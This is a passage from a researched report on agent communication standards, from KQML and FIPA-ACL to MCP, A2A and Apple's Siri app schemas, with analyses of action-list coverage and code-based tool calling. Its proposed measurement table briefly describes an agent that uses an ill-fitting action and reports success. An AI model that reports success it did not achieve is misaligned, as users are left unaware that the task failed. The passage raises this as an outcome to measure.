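FIPA, whose members included France Télécom, British Telecom and Siemens, set out to provide an official standard that formally defined every act. Its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 acts. Four are primitives: "inform", "request", "confirm" and "disconfirm". FIPA builds the rest from these, including "agree", "refuse", "propose" and "subscribe". An agent has to support only "not-understood", but any other act it uses must follow FIPA's definition.

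The definition of "inform" has a precondition (FP) and an intended effect (RE):

```
<i, inform(j, φ)>
  FP:  B_i φ ∧ ¬B_i(Bif_j φ ∨ Uif_j φ)
  RE:  B_j φ
```

The symbols have these meanings:

- i is the sender, j is the receiver, and φ is a statement such as "The appointment is at ten".
- B_i φ means that i believes φ.
- Bif_j φ means that j either believes φ or believes that φ is false.
- Uif_j φ means that j is unsure about φ but leans one way or the other.
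- ∨ means "or", while ∧ and ¬ mean "and" and "not", as before.

The sender must therefore believe the statement and must not believe that the receiver already has an opinion about it, though it doesn't have to find out. The intended effect is that the receiver believes the statement too, but FIPA does not guarantee this, because the receiver may not trust the sender.

FIPA wrote the preconditions so that only one act would fit each situation. Suppose the user's assistant believes that the appointment is at ten and wants the sister's assistant to believe it too:

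| What the user's assistant believes about the other | Act it may use |
|---|---|
| Nothing that suggests an opinion | Inform that the appointment is at ten |
| It thinks ten is likely but isn't sure | Confirm that the appointment is at ten |
| It thinks the appointment is not, or probably not, at ten | Disconfirm that the appointment is not at ten |
| It already believes that the appointment is at ten | None of these |

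FIPA defines the more complex acts in the same terms. If the sister's assistant replies "agree" to a request for a lift, FIPA defines the reply as an "inform" that the assistant intends to provide the lift once any stated condition holds. This is weaker than the commitment the user needs, because it creates no obligation to the user. FIPA defines an intention as a lasting goal that the agent keeps until it believes it has succeeded or can't succeed, but that is still a fact about the agent's own state.

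The definitions also assume that agents are sincere. FIPA acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might want to be insincere, for example to protect confidential information, but leaves such cases outside the specification. An assistant told "don't tell work why" could still send "refuse" if the manager asked about the dentist, although the refusal might make the manager suspicious.

### Singh's objection to private beliefs

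Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, argued in 1998 that definitions of this kind could never keep a language uniform. He wrote that if two agents fail to work together, a useful standard should let someone determine which one broke the rules. A definition based on beliefs makes this impossible, because nobody outside an agent can establish what it believes.

Access to the agent's code doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an agent counts as believing that it is raining only if the word "raining" appears in a part of its memory labelled "beliefs". This test would exclude most practical agents, which have no such part. Two agents with identical entries there might also behave quite differently, because the rest of their code differs. Without such a test, anyone can attribute any belief to an agent. Singh concluded that a designer could then satisfy the standard by adding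 a comment that the code was correct.

*Multiagent Systems* gives the example of a merchant who tells a customer that a shipment will arrive on Wednesday, but it doesn't. The merchant may have been mistaken, lied, or been unsure but keen to make the sale. Under FIPA's definition, the merchant used "inform" correctly only in the first case, but the customer can't tell which case it was without auditing the merchant's databases.

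People who disagreed with Singh on other matters accepted this part of his argument. Labrou and colleagues, including KQML's own developers, considered conformance testing an unsolved problem. FIPA required every agent claiming conformance to follow the formulas, but said it had not solved the problem of testing this and would work on it later.

Singh also objected that the conditions forbid ordinary remarks. Two agents, Avi and Bob, have been negotiating, and Avi wants to close with "Okay, so the price is $5". Avi can't use "inform" because it knows that Bob already believes this, and it can't use "confirm" because Bob isn't unsure. Singh was criticizing Arcol, the France Télécom language on which FIPA based its draft, but FIPA kept the condition on "inform" in the 2002 standard.

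Arcol's conditions suited its original purpose of letting a program converse with a human user. *Response to FIPA Call For Proposals* offers FIPA a related technology, ARTIMIS, developed for telecom services that need "cooperative interaction with human users". Someone booking a train ticket gains nothing by misleading the booking program, and the program is designed to help, but two companies negotiating a price have reasons to mislead each other.

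Another objection was that the lists left out most kinds of act. Singh divided the acts that agents need into seven categories: assertives, directives, commissives, permissives, prohibitives, declaratives and expressives. KQML and Arcol had acts in only the first two. Neither had a separate act for permissives such as "You may move the appointment" or prohibitives such as "Don't tell work why", though agents need both to delegate work. FIPA's later "agree" looks like a commissive but is defined as a statement about the sender, as one would expect from Singh's argument.

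Singh also reported that KQML agents were notorious for replacing all their acts with variants of "tell". Instead of asking for the price of IBM shares with "ask-one", an agent could send a "tell" saying it wanted to know the price. According to the textbook, KQML gave designers no clear basis for choosing a performative, so they often used "tell" for everything and put the meaning into the content in their own way. The message still had a standard label, but another team's program couldn't act on it without knowing the sender's private conventions.

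Neither Singh nor the textbook, which he helped write, gives a count of such messages. But the explanation is plausible, and KQML's developers had anticipated the risk. Mayfield and colleagues wrote that a very small set of performatives would force designers to put extra meaning into the content, while a large set would contain overlapping acts. They hoped that KQML's set avoided both problems.

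### Meaning as a public commitment

Singh proposed defining messages by the commitments they create between agents, which others can observe. The textbook writes a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent): the debtor owes the creditor the consequent if the antecedent becomes true. In its example, a bookseller called EBook offers Alice the novel *Brave New World* (BNW) for $12:

| Event | Commitment afterwards |
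|---|---|
| EBook makes the offer | C(EBook, Alice, $12, BNW) |
| Alice pays $12 | C(EBook, Alice, ⊤, BNW) |
| EBook sends the book | None |

The symbol ⊤ means "true", so once Alice pays, EBook owes her the book unconditionally. Sending the book discharges the commitment. If EBook never sends it, anyone with the offer and the record of payment can see that EBook is at fault, whatever EBook believed when it made the offer.

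This approach also puts fewer limits on the order of events. EBook may send the book before Alice pays, which also discharges the commitment. In a protocol that specifies only a sequence of messages, the same helpful act would be a violation. The creditor can release the debtor, and the debtor can cancel a commitment or delegate it to another agent, within the rules the participants have agreed on.

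Outsiders can check even sincerity if it is defined by a rule about behavior. Singh suggested a rule that a seller must quote the same price to every buyer within a given period. Two buyers can check compliance by comparing their quotes, without knowing what the seller believes.

A general label such as "tell" is also too vague to show what the sender is committing to. In ordinary commerce, a price quote is an offer to sell at that price, but a stock quote normally only reports the price of the last trade. The stock server's "tell" with the content (PRICE IBM 14) could be either, and a buyer who takes it for an offer will expect shares at 14. *Multiagent Systems* therefore recommends separate messages for each field of business, defined by the commitments they create, instead of a dozen or so acts meant to suit every purpose.

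In *Research Directions in Agent Communication* (Chopra, Artikis and colleagues, 2013), nine researchers agreed that meaning in open systems has to rest on social concepts and that FIPA's definitions are unsuitable there. They considered commitments important but disagreed about how much commitments can achieve. Frank Dignum objected that commitments only move the problem, because a commitment doesn't determine how an agent will behave unless some institution enforces it. Andrew Jones and Alexander Artikis thought some interactions might also need a concept of institutional power, such as an auctioneer's power to declare an auction open.

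Chopra pointed out that messages can cross in transit, so two agents may have different records of the same conversation. Suppose EBook withdraws its offer just as Alice pays. Alice's records show a commitment to send the book, and EBook's show none. Public meaning settles such a dispute only if the rules also specify which message counts when two cross. Chopra had worked on rules of this kind, but called them just a beginning.

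Singh went further in the same paper and argued that researchers should stop trying to design a general-purpose language. The meaning of a message depends on where people use it, so each community should define its own messages. Researchers could then standardize how communities write their definitions. On this view, a list can keep one meaning only among people who share a practice and have agreed on what each entry commits them to.

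### Four explanations for the decline

Singh and Chopra blame the failure of KQML and FIPA-ACL on how the languages defined their speech acts. Chopra (2025) repeated the argument on the World Wide Web Consortium's web agents mailing list on July 6, 2025. He welcomed the group's interest in applying older research to the new agents, but warned that both languages were "unsuited to engineering multiagent systems" and that their semantics were "ill-conceived". He added that FIPA's protocols covered only a handful of interaction patterns. He asked the group not to "repeat the mistakes of the past" and recommended methods that he, Singh and others had developed, so he had a stake in the argument.

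There is good evidence that the definitions were flawed, but less evidence that the flaws caused the decline. Many developers ignored the definitions. According to *Multiagent Systems*, people used FIPA's message sequences and the well-regarded JADE platform, but never its formal semantics. The *Jade Semantics Add-on Programmer's guide* confirms that JADE itself did not explicitly take the semantics into account. The add-on was an attempt to use them, so "never" is slightly too strong. It could, for example, stop an agent from sending an "inform" that contained an action instead of a statement. Definitions that most developers ignored can hardly have driven them away, but they did fail to keep the acts' meanings consistent, since each team followed its own interpretation.

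Others blame the effort of maintaining ontologies. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) attributes FIPA-ACL's limited uptake to complex ontology management and wordy XML messages. It also blames KQML's "heavyweight XML-style encodings", but KQML used parentheses in the style of the programming language Lisp. In 1999, Labrou and colleagues were still asking whether XML should replace them. The point about ontologies is plausible, since two programs had to share definitions before they could exchange facts. But the survey's discussion gives no figures for the effort this took, and its mistake about KQML makes it a less reliable source on the history.

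A third explanation, with better evidence from the time, is that the agent languages didn't build on the web. Labrou and colleagues observed that the languages had developed apart from mainstream internet technology. No major company had shown interest in them, and no internet standards body had them on its agenda. Developers could already use the web's tools to exchange data between programs. The success of later protocols that run over ordinary web connections fits this explanation, but it doesn't show that KQML would have spread if it had used the web too.

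Labrou and colleagues thought that KQML implementations failed to work together mainly because nobody had a real motive to make them do so. Research groups gained nothing from connecting their agents to those of other groups, and there was no common service where developers could register their agents. They had some reason to blame circumstances instead of the language, since Labrou and colleagues were developers of KQML themselves, but they also knew the projects at first hand. FIPA-ACL had hardly any users as of spring 1998, and nobody had published an account of a deployed system that used it.

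Lack of demand therefore best explains why KQML's dialects stayed separate in the 1990s. The problem with private beliefs suggests that the languages would not have kept one meaning even if demand had existed. All four explanations rely on the judgment of people in the field rather than a survey of the developers who gave up the languages.

### What A2A, MCP and NLIP kept

There is now demand for standard agent protocols. *A Technical Taxonomy of LLM Agent Communication Protocols* (2026) treats them as a prerequisite for reliable cooperation in large multi-agent systems. Among recent protocols, the Model Context Protocol (MCP), from Anthropic, connects an agent to tools, while the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), now with the Linux Foundation, connects agents to each other. The Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP), which the standards organization Ecma International published in December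 2025, is built around messages in ordinary language.

*From Multi-Agent Systems and the Semantic Web to Agentic AI* (2025) compares FIPA-ACL with the first two, and the main differences are these:

| | FIPA-ACL | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connects | Agents with agents | Agents with tools | Agents with agents |
| Source of meaning | Logical formulas and shared ontologies | Schemas that a model interprets | Descriptions that a model interprets |
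| How an agent announces what it can do | Registration with a management service | A server lists its tools | An "Agent Card" at a known web address |

The new protocols still separate a message's outer form from its content. They also have a version of KQML's "advertise": programs announce what they can do through MCP's tool lists and A2A's Agent Cards. The new protocols dropped the formal definitions and the requirement for a shared ontology, but they work over ordinary web connections and are easy for developers to adopt.

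*A Layered Protocol Architecture for the Internet of Agents* (2025) criticizes all three for standardizing the format of messages but not their meaning. In its example, a travel agent program sends a booking program a well-formed request to book a flight, with the details in ordinary language. The booking program can extract the task but needs a language model to interpret the details. If the text asks for a flight "next Friday", one model may interpret that as this week's Friday and another as the Friday after. KQML's content field left a similar gap, but its designers expected the two programs to name a common ontology.

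A KQML program usually couldn't process another team's private version of "tell", but a language model can often work out what the sender meant. When a model misunderstands, however, the failure is harder to notice. The KQML program could reply "sorry" or "error", which showed that the two sides had not understood each other. A model is more likely to produce a plausible interpretation and continue.

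Researchers now use speech-act labels mainly to study agents. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) has language-model agents play the deception game *Among Us* and talk freely, without having to choose labels, and then sorts their messages into Searle's five classes.

Some designers want to bring back more structure. *G2CP* (2026) observes that agents built on language models typically communicate in natural language, and proposes that they instead exchange operations on a shared graph of facts. Both agents use the same identifier for each item, so they don't have to work out whether two names refer to the same thing. This works only if the agents already share a graph, and agents from two companies that have never dealt with each other usually don't.

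### Testing whether a modern list keeps its meaning

A valid call shows only that two programs agree on the form of an action. The earlier schema for move_event doesn't specify whether to notify the other invitees, what to do if the new hour is taken, or whether to keep the old slot until the dental practice replies. Two calendar companies could decide these points differently and both accept the call.

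Testers could check for such differences by giving several teams only the published definition, having each team build the action, and sending every version the same calls. They would then compare the effects, such as which events moved and who received a message. The calls should include values with ambiguous units, such as AP2's price limit of 100.50. Testers should also have different language models write the calls from the same user requests, because a list has no stable meaning if one model uses move_event to propose a new time and another uses it only after everyone has agreed.

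Singh's standard adds a test for when something goes wrong. Suppose the sister's assistant accepts a request for a lift and nobody turns up. Using the definition of "accept" and only the message records, an outsider should be able to determine whether the sister owed the user a lift and whether she had withdrawn in time. If the answer depends on what one of the models "meant", the list has the same weakness as FIPA's "inform".

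The collapse into "tell" suggests tracking the share of requests that agents send through a general entry such as send_message when a more specific one exists. If that share keeps rising, developers are again putting the meaning into free text.

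## How much of what people ask for a list can cover

Even if every company gave move_event the same meaning, users would still ask for things that no entry on the list covers. Coverage is the share of requests that an agent can carry out with the listed actions. It depends largely on how often people ask for something unusual, as a hypothetical calculation shows.

Suppose users make 10,000 types of request, and each type needs its own entry. Suppose also that the types follow Zipf's law, a pattern best known from word counts, in which the second most common item turns up half as often as the first, the third a third as often, and so on. A list of the n commonest types then covers this share of requests:

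share(n) = H(n) / H(10,000), where H(n) = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/n

| Entries on the list | Share of requests covered |
|---|---|
| 10 | 30% |
| 100 | 53% |
| 1,000 | 76% |
| 3,760 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100% |

The first 100 entries cover more than half of all requests, and the next 900 add only 23 percentage points. The thousandth entry serves about one request in 10,000, but someone still has to write, test and update it.

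The result depends heavily on the assumed distribution. If frequency fell with the square of the rank, 100 entries would cover more than 99% of requests. The calculation also ignores that an agent can combine entries to serve many more types of request than the list contains.

A task that combines several actions fails if the list is missing any one of them. If a task needs five actions and the list has an independent 95% chance of covering each, it covers 0.95^5, or about 77%, of such tasks. To cover 95% of them, it would need to cover about 99% of the actions. Real gaps are probably not independent, so with 95% of actions covered, the share of tasks covered could range from 75%, if no task is missing more than one action, to 95%, if every task with a gap is missing all five.

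### Unfamiliar words and missing actions

The calculation assumes that software recognizes every request the list covers. For a long time it often didn't, because people use many different words for the same thing. In a 1987 study of the words people choose for things such as text-editing commands and recipes, George Furnas and colleagues at Bell Communications Research found that two people chose the same word less than 20% of the time. A program that accepted only its designer's favorite word for each command would therefore fail on most first attempts, so the researchers recommended accepting many synonyms.

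Developers' training phrases for voice assistants were synonyms of this kind. They caused another problem because the software tried to match everything a customer said to some intent. Amazon warned developers in 2018 that Alexa might match an unrelated request to one of their intents and give an unexpected response. Its solution was a fallback intent for requests that fit nothing else. A trip planner could then respond to a request unrelated to trips by explaining what it could do. Amazon also gave developers an anonymized summary of past requests to help them add missing intents.

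A fallback helps only if the software detects that a request doesn't fit. In 2019, Larson and colleagues published CLINC150, a test with 150 intents in ten domains, such as banking and travel, and 1,200 requests that matched none of them. The classifiers they tried usually chose the right intent when there was one, but were much worse at recognizing requests that had none, and often assigned these to one of the 150 intents.

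Language models handle unfamiliar wording far better than those classifiers did, but they can't take an action that isn't on the list. A study of coverage therefore has to separate requests the software misunderstood from requests it understood but had no action for.

### Web tasks as programs written in advance

*Position* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that lists of actions can cover a great deal of what people ask for. The paper is about agents that use websites. Most of these agents follow a loop called ReAct, in which the model looks at a page, chooses a click or a keystroke, looks at the result and chooses again. Any review or advertisement on the page can therefore influence the next action.

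Piet and colleagues propose that web agents should "compile and execute" instead, which extends CaMeL's fixed plans to websites. Each site would offer a list of functions with typed fields. A language model would read the user's request and the descriptions of these functions, and write a complete program before it saw any page. One of their examples is the request "Add the best noise canceling headphones under $200 to my cart". The program might look like this:

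```
items = search_products("noise canceling headphones")
cheap = [i for i in items if i.price < 200]
best  = max(cheap, key=rating)
add_to_cart(best)
```

Ordinary software then runs the program. If a step needs judgment, such as deciding whether a review is negative, the program can call a quarantined model, as in CaMeL.

To find out how many tasks would fit this design, Piet and colleagues went through WebArena, a benchmark with 860 tasks on six simulated websites. For each task, annotators judged whether someone could write the program in advance from only the user's request and the list of functions, assuming that list was complete. They sorted the tasks into those that needed no model while the program ran, those that needed one only to process data, and those whose steps depended on instructions found during the task.

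| Website | Tasks | No model call at run time | Model call needed to process data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 192 | 154 (80%) | 38 (20%) |
| Wikipedia | 23 | 2 (9%) | 21 (91%) |
| Discussion forum | 129 | 106 (82%) | 23 (18%) |
| Map | 128 | 101 (79%) | 27 (21%) |
| GitLab, for sharing code | 204 | 185 (91%) | 19 (9%) |
| Shop management | 184 | 151 (82%) | 33 (18%) |
| All six | 860 | 699 (81%) | 161 (19%) |

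No task needed a new plan partway through. The tasks that needed a model call included finding customers dissatisfied with a product, working out that "Liberty Bell city" means Philadelphia, and copying the "best" repository for a certain kind of software.

### What the WebArena result leaves untested

The annotators answered a question that assumed a complete list, one with every action the site offers its users. Such a list almost by definition contains the actions needed for any task a person can do on the site. The study therefore shows that people could plan these tasks in advance, which is useful to know because many developers assume that web agents have to improvise. It does not estimate how much a real list covers.

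Piet and colleagues give such an estimate for one of the six sites, a discussion forum. Its software, Postmill, offers programs 16 functions, which support only 33% of the forum's 129 tasks, although all 129 would fit a complete list. GitLab offers hundreds of functions, but some tasks are still possible only through its web pages, such as generating the token for a private news feed. Developers can fill such gaps with code that clicks through the pages, but they may have to repair it whenever the site changes. Piet and colleagues regard the difference between the two percentages as their central finding, and conclude that secure web agents mainly need better interfaces.

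A complete list would also be long. One website may offer hundreds or thousands of functions, far more than the twenty that OpenAI suggests as a soft limit, so Piet and colleagues had the model search short summaries first in their exploratory work. An agent can still miss an action this way if the summary describes it badly.

Nobody ran an agent on the tasks for this analysis. Even when a program could do a task, a model may find it hard to write, and the program can respond only to problems its author anticipated. If a user mistypes "furniture" as "furnture", the program may search for the misspelled word, find nothing and stop. An agent that looks at each result would notice the empty page and correct the spelling. Piet and colleagues suggest asking the user about unclear requests beforehand and writing error handling into the program. They accept that the ReAct loop works better for open-ended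 exploration and for sites that change often.

The labelling was also fairly informal. One annotator labelled all the tasks for each site, and the six annotators then reviewed the labels together until they agreed. No second person labelled the tasks independently, so it is unknown how often two people would reach the same answer. Some labels are debatable, such as the headphone program's use of "highest rated" for "best", since a buyer who cares most about comfort might want a different pair.

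The more serious limitation is that benchmark tasks are not a sample of what people ask for. Benchmark writers choose tasks that can be done on the site and have a result somebody can check. WebArena has no task like "Read my emails and complete all the action items", which would require a new plan partway through, although the CaMeL tests described earlier did include such requests. A benchmark with tasks chosen this way is also unlikely to include a condition like "don't tell work why", because no single page on the site would show whether the agent had kept to it.

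### Apple's thirteen domains

Apple introduced a fixed list to the public in 2026, when it rebuilt Siri around a large language model and named it Siri AI. An iPhone app offers its actions to the system as "app intents", pieces of code with typed fields. With iOS 27, Apple introduced app schemas, its own definitions of common actions. A developer adds a line of code to an intent to declare that it follows a schema. If an email app does this for the schema for creating a draft, Siri can call that intent when a user wants to write an email. Apple supplies the sample phrases and trains the model, so the developer doesn't have to guess how people will word the request.

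The schemas belong to domains, which mostly correspond to kinds of app. Apple's *App schema domains* listed 23 of them in August 2026, and Siri could act through only 13:

| Group | Domains | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Primary | Audio, calendar, camera, clock, files, mail, maps, messages, notes, phone, photos, reminders, system and in-app search | Siri can carry out the actions |
| Single-purpose | Assistant, visual intelligence | Each connects an app to one other part of the system, such as search through the camera |
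| Shortcuts only | Books, browser, journaling, presentation, reader, spreadsheet, whiteboard, word processor | Users can build the actions into their own automations, but Siri can't find them |

A word processor could therefore follow Apple's schemas exactly and still be unable to take an editing request from Siri.

Developers soon found actions that fit none of the 13 domains. In *Confused about App Intents integration in iOS27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, zulfishah asked about an app whose users create tags and attach them to contacts. Another developer in the thread pointed to Apple's own sample code for a hiking app. A hiker could not ask Siri to compare routes because no domain covered trails. In a second thread, *Adopting AppIntents and AppEntities for Apple Intelligence*, somebody wanted users to be able to say "set the bass on the bedroom speaker to 4", and others asked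 about visit logs and charts. The list also had no finance domain.

The last of the 13 domains was Apple's partial answer. Any app can adopt its two actions, according to Apple's *System and in-app search*. One searches the app, and the other opens an item in it. At its developer conference in June, Apple (2026) gave the example of a user asking Siri to order a bicycle from a marketplace app. Siri opens the app at its search results, and the user continues by hand. A count of requests that matched an entry would include this one, even though Siri did only the search and did not place the order.

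Developers could also fall back on App Shortcuts, an older feature that let them write their own trigger phrases for up to ten intents per app. An Apple engineer wrote in *Does Siri AI work with app Intents that don't fit any Schemas?* that Siri now also recognized similar wording, but a developer replied that the phrases still had to be exact. If the developer was right, users still had to match the developer's choice of words, which is the problem Furnas and colleagues described in 1987.

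These complaints do not show that the 13 domains cover few requests. Developers whose apps fit a domain had no reason to post, and the domains may cover a much larger share of requests than of apps. If most of what people ask their phones for is alarms, messages, music and directions, a dozen domains could cover most requests and still exclude most apps. Apple has not published figures showing what share of requests the domains cover.

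### Apple's reasons for fixed schemas, and its change of course

During the June session, a developer asked why Apple had gone for hard-coded schemas when other companies let developers describe "skills" in ordinary text. Apple's engineers gave four reasons:

- **Consistency.** Someone who has learned to send a message through Siri in one app can do it the same way in any other app that follows the schemas.
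- **Privacy.** They described Apple's approach as intelligence that is personal and private to the user. They said less about how schemas in particular contribute to this.
- **Confirmation.** If Siri knows what an action does, it can ask before doing something risky, such as sending money. It might delete a user's own calendar event at once but ask first if other people share the event.
- **Translation.** Apple can prepare the phrases for each schema in many languages, so developers don't have to.

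Most of these reasons depend on the system knowing what an action means, a property that KQML's performatives lost. The argument about confirmation is the most convincing, since a system can't recognize a risky action if it knows only that the action has a name and some fields. But none of the four reasons is a claim that the domains cover what users want, and the engineers promised to keep improving the system. Their example of sending money had no domain of its own.

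Apple changed course five months later. Tsai (2026), in *Siri AI Open to “All” Developers*, quotes Apple's announcement of a developer preview for the test version of iOS 27.3. In the preview, any app can offer its own actions to Siri, whether or not they match a schema. Developers can also add skills, which are text files that explain how to combine several actions. This is close to what the developer asked for in June.

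*Finally, Apple Frees us from Domains* (Morgan, 2026) gives the example of Elite Hoops, an app for basketball coaches. The app already had intents for creating a player and opening a team, but Siri could not choose and combine them freely because no domain described basketball. With App Shortcuts, a coach could say only "add a player to a team in Elite Hoops", and Siri would then ask for the name, team, position and number. With the new system, the coach should be able to give all four details in a single request and ask Siri to open the team afterwards. Morgan was describing what Apple had designed the preview to do, and did not report a test.

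The change has not reached most users yet. In November, Voorhees (2026) wrote in *Notes from Apple's Siri AI Labs* that the released Siri AI was still limited to its defined domains, apart from App Shortcuts, and that developers would be able to ship the new actions in the App Store in the spring. Apple is keeping the schemas and still recommends them as the most dependable way to get a response from Siri. Each app may offer up to 40 actions of its own, and a skill can chain up to 32 calls.

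Apple's decision is good evidence that one central list was too narrow for the range of apps on its phones, because the company had already built the list and had strong reasons to keep it. Each developer now writes their own list, so someone who knows basketball decides which basketball actions exist. This loses some of the consistency Apple's engineers had defended, since two apps may use the same name for different actions. Coverage still depends on what each developer thought to include. For example, a coach who wants to know which players get along will need an action for that, or information from which the model can work it out.

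### What usage studies can show

Companies that run assistants receive far more requests than any benchmark contains, and some have published how these requests divide into categories. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat, which people use mainly at work. A language model sorted 175,274 prompts from one week in February 2026 into a fixed set of intents. Almost 60% were requests for information or for help improving a text. About 8% were ambiguous or fit no other category.

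A list would not necessarily cover the other 92%, because the categories describe what a request is about, while an agent needs an action with the right fields. A classifier would probably file the request about the dentist appointment under managing meetings, although the assistant's four calendar and message functions could not fully express it. A request can also be hard to classify but easy to carry out. A prompt such as "give me 10 more" is ambiguous on its own but easy for a model that has the rest of the conversation, which is why Counts and colleagues showed the classifier three other prompts for context.

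Editing text made up almost a quarter of all the prompts. A developer could cover all of these with a single function, edit_text(text, instruction), but only because the second field is free text. The list would then score very well on coverage, but a checker would have almost nothing to check. A coverage figure is therefore hard to interpret unless it is reported with the number of requests that went through free-text fields or similarly open-ended tools.

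Counts and colleagues also sorted conversations by work activity, using a US government classification with 332 activities at the level they chose. Their results give a rough test of the opening calculation. Of the 169 activities common enough to measure reliably, the top 25 accounted for about two-thirds of what users were trying to do. Zipf's law predicts 67% for the top 25 of 169. The match suggests that the long tail in the calculation is realistic, at least for office work, though one figure doesn't prove that requests follow the law.

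The tail may be longer than that figure implies. The researchers sampled 105,000 conversations, but the user goals they counted add up to only about 70,000. This suggests that in roughly a third of conversations, the user's goal matched no activity or only activities too rare to include. Excluding rare activities makes sense in a study of common uses because it removes classification errors, but a fixed list is most likely to miss rare requests.

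The mix of requests also changes quickly. Over 114 days in 2025, requests for information fell from 38% to 33% of the total, while requests to improve a text rose from less than 22% to 28.5%. A list that suited users in June would have suited them slightly less well in September. Part of such a change may come from users learning what the assistant does well. Any estimate based on logs can miss things users want, because they stop asking for what has failed before.

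Studies of agents that act on other software have similar limits. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) sorts requests to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, into a fixed set of tasks, and finds that a large share involve running, understanding and checking software as well as writing it. These categories describe Codex's work after the fact and do not limit it. Codex can write code and run commands, so it can do many things for which nobody has written a specific action.

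*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) examines 177,436 agent tools that developers published for the Model Context Protocol between November 2024 and February 2026. Software development accounted for 67% of the tools and 90% of the downloads, which gives some reason to expect a list to cover programming better than tasks such as rescheduling a dental appointment. The data include only actions that developers chose to list, so they omit requests for which users found no tool.

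### How to measure coverage

A direct measurement would start with requests from people who don't know what is on the list. Researchers could contact a random sample of users at random times over several weeks and ask what they would like an assistant to do at that moment. The list should be final before anyone collects the requests, so that nobody can add entries to fit them. An agent limited to the list would then attempt each request, and the person who made it would judge the result. That person should be able to revise the request after seeing a first attempt, because some people, like the essay writers in Kim and colleagues' example, can't say what they want until they see something close to it.

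A single percentage would hide too much, so the researchers should count several outcomes separately:

| Outcome | Example |
|---|---|
| Listed actions with limited fields complete the request | The agent sets an alarm for seven |
| A free-text field or general-purpose tool does the essential part | The agent writes to the sister and asks for a lift |
| The agent completes only a first step | Siri opens a page of bicycles |
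| The agent uses an entry that doesn't fit | It adds a reminder to buy a bicycle and reports success |
| The agent recognizes that it can't help | It explains that it has no action for comparing trails |

The first row is the relevant measure for people who want every step checked. Users don't care whether a field was free text, so the first two rows together measure what matters to them. The cases in the fourth row are the modern form of the problem in CLINC150. They do more harm than those in the fifth, because the user may not find out that anything went wrong.

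Some requests will fail because the model makes a mistake, even though the list contains every action it needs. To separate these failures from those caused by missing actions, the same model should attempt the same requests again with a general-purpose tool, such as control of a whole computer. If it succeeds only with that tool, the list probably lacks a necessary action. If it fails both times, two people should judge independently whether the listed actions would have been enough.

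A study of 1,000 requests would be large enough to estimate the overall share with a margin of error of about three percentage points. The researchers wouldn't need to discover every rare type of request. If 240 of the 1,000 fall outside the list, then about 24% of all requests probably do, even if no two of the 240 are alike. The study would need more requests to compare groups of users, or to find out whether the requests outside the list matter more to people than the ones it covers.

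Apple is well placed to do part of this now. It could test Siri on the same requests, with the same apps and model, once with the 13 domains and once with the custom actions in the iOS 27.3 preview. The difference in results would show how much Apple's own list misses, and the requests that failed both times would show what the developers' lists still leave out.

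## What agents lose when they call listed functions one at a time

An agent can have every action it needs on its list and still do a task badly because of how it has to call them. With ordinary function calling, the model proposes one call, or several independent calls, and waits for the results before deciding what to do next. Some developers instead let the model write a short program that calls the same functions. This lets the agent combine the functions by storing results, repeating a call in a loop and making one call depend on another.

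### Thirty invoices, checked two ways

Suppose a user asks an agent to check November's 30 invoices and flag any duplicates. The agent has three functions:

```
list_invoices(month)
get_invoice(invoice_id)
flag_duplicate(invoice_id, original_id)
```

The model can call these with JSON, or it can write this program:

```
seen = {}
for id in list_invoices("November"):
    inv = get_invoice(id)
    key = (inv.supplier, inv.number, inv.amount)
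    if key in seen:
        flag_duplicate(id, seen[key])
    else:
        seen[key] = id
```

If two of the invoices are duplicates, the number of model turns is as follows:

| Method | Turns | Total |
|---|---|---|
| One JSON call per turn | 1 to list, 30 to fetch, 2 to flag, 1 to report | 34 |
| Several JSON calls per turn | 1 to list, 1 to fetch, 1 to flag, 1 to report | 4 |
| A program | 1 to write it, 1 to report | 2 |

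A model that can make several calls at once therefore saves most of the turns without writing any code. But it still has to read all 30 invoices and spot a match among 435 possible pairs, while the program compares the fields exactly. An exact comparison would miss the duplicate if a supplier sent the same bill once as "0412" and once as "INV-412", though a model that read both might notice it.

### CodeAct

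Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, made an influential early case for having agents act through code. In their system, CodeAct, the model writes Python, receives the output or error message, and can then write more. They compared this with calls in JSON and in a fixed text format, testing 17 models on 82 tasks in areas such as finance and travel planning. Most tasks needed several calls to several tools.

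Code had the highest success rate, or tied for it, with 12 of the 17 models. The strongest model, a version of GPT-4 from late 2023, solved 74.4% of the tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON. It also needed about two fewer turns per task when it used code. The claim that code raises success by up to 20 percentage points comes from the difference between this one model's results with code and with text. No open-weight model of the time solved more than 16% of the tasks in any format.

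Wang and colleagues also tested tasks that needed only one call. On these, the same GPT-4 model scored 76.7% with code and 82.7% with JSON. This suggests that its large gain on the harder tasks came from combining calls rather than from writing each call more accurately. Part of the gain may also have come from Python itself, which let the models do arithmetic and process text without a listed function for it.

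### A larger test in 2026

Models have improved greatly since then, and developers have trained many of them specifically to make JSON calls. In August 2026, Patel, Sen and colleagues repeated the comparison with 14 OpenAI and Anthropic models released between November 2024 and July 2026 (*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling*). They used 309 entries from BFCL v4, a standard test of whether a model calls the right functions with the right arguments. For the code version, they turned each function's schema into a Python function with the same name and typed fields.

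Eleven of the 14 models did as well or better with code. These are some of the results:

| Model | Correct with JSON | Correct with code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 72.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 73.5% | 84.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 80.9% | 87.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5% | 86.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8% | 84.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 81.9% | 62.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 79.3% | 55.0% |
| GPT-4o | 81.9% | 55.0% |
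| Average of all 14 | 78.6% | 77.0% |

The average is slightly lower with code than with JSON because three models lost between 20 and 27 points by making the same formatting error. In programs of more than one line, they wrote the two characters "\n" where Python needs an actual line break, even though the prompt had warned against this. The programs then failed with a syntax error and scored zero. Without these three models, the average is 78.0% with JSON and 82.3% with code.

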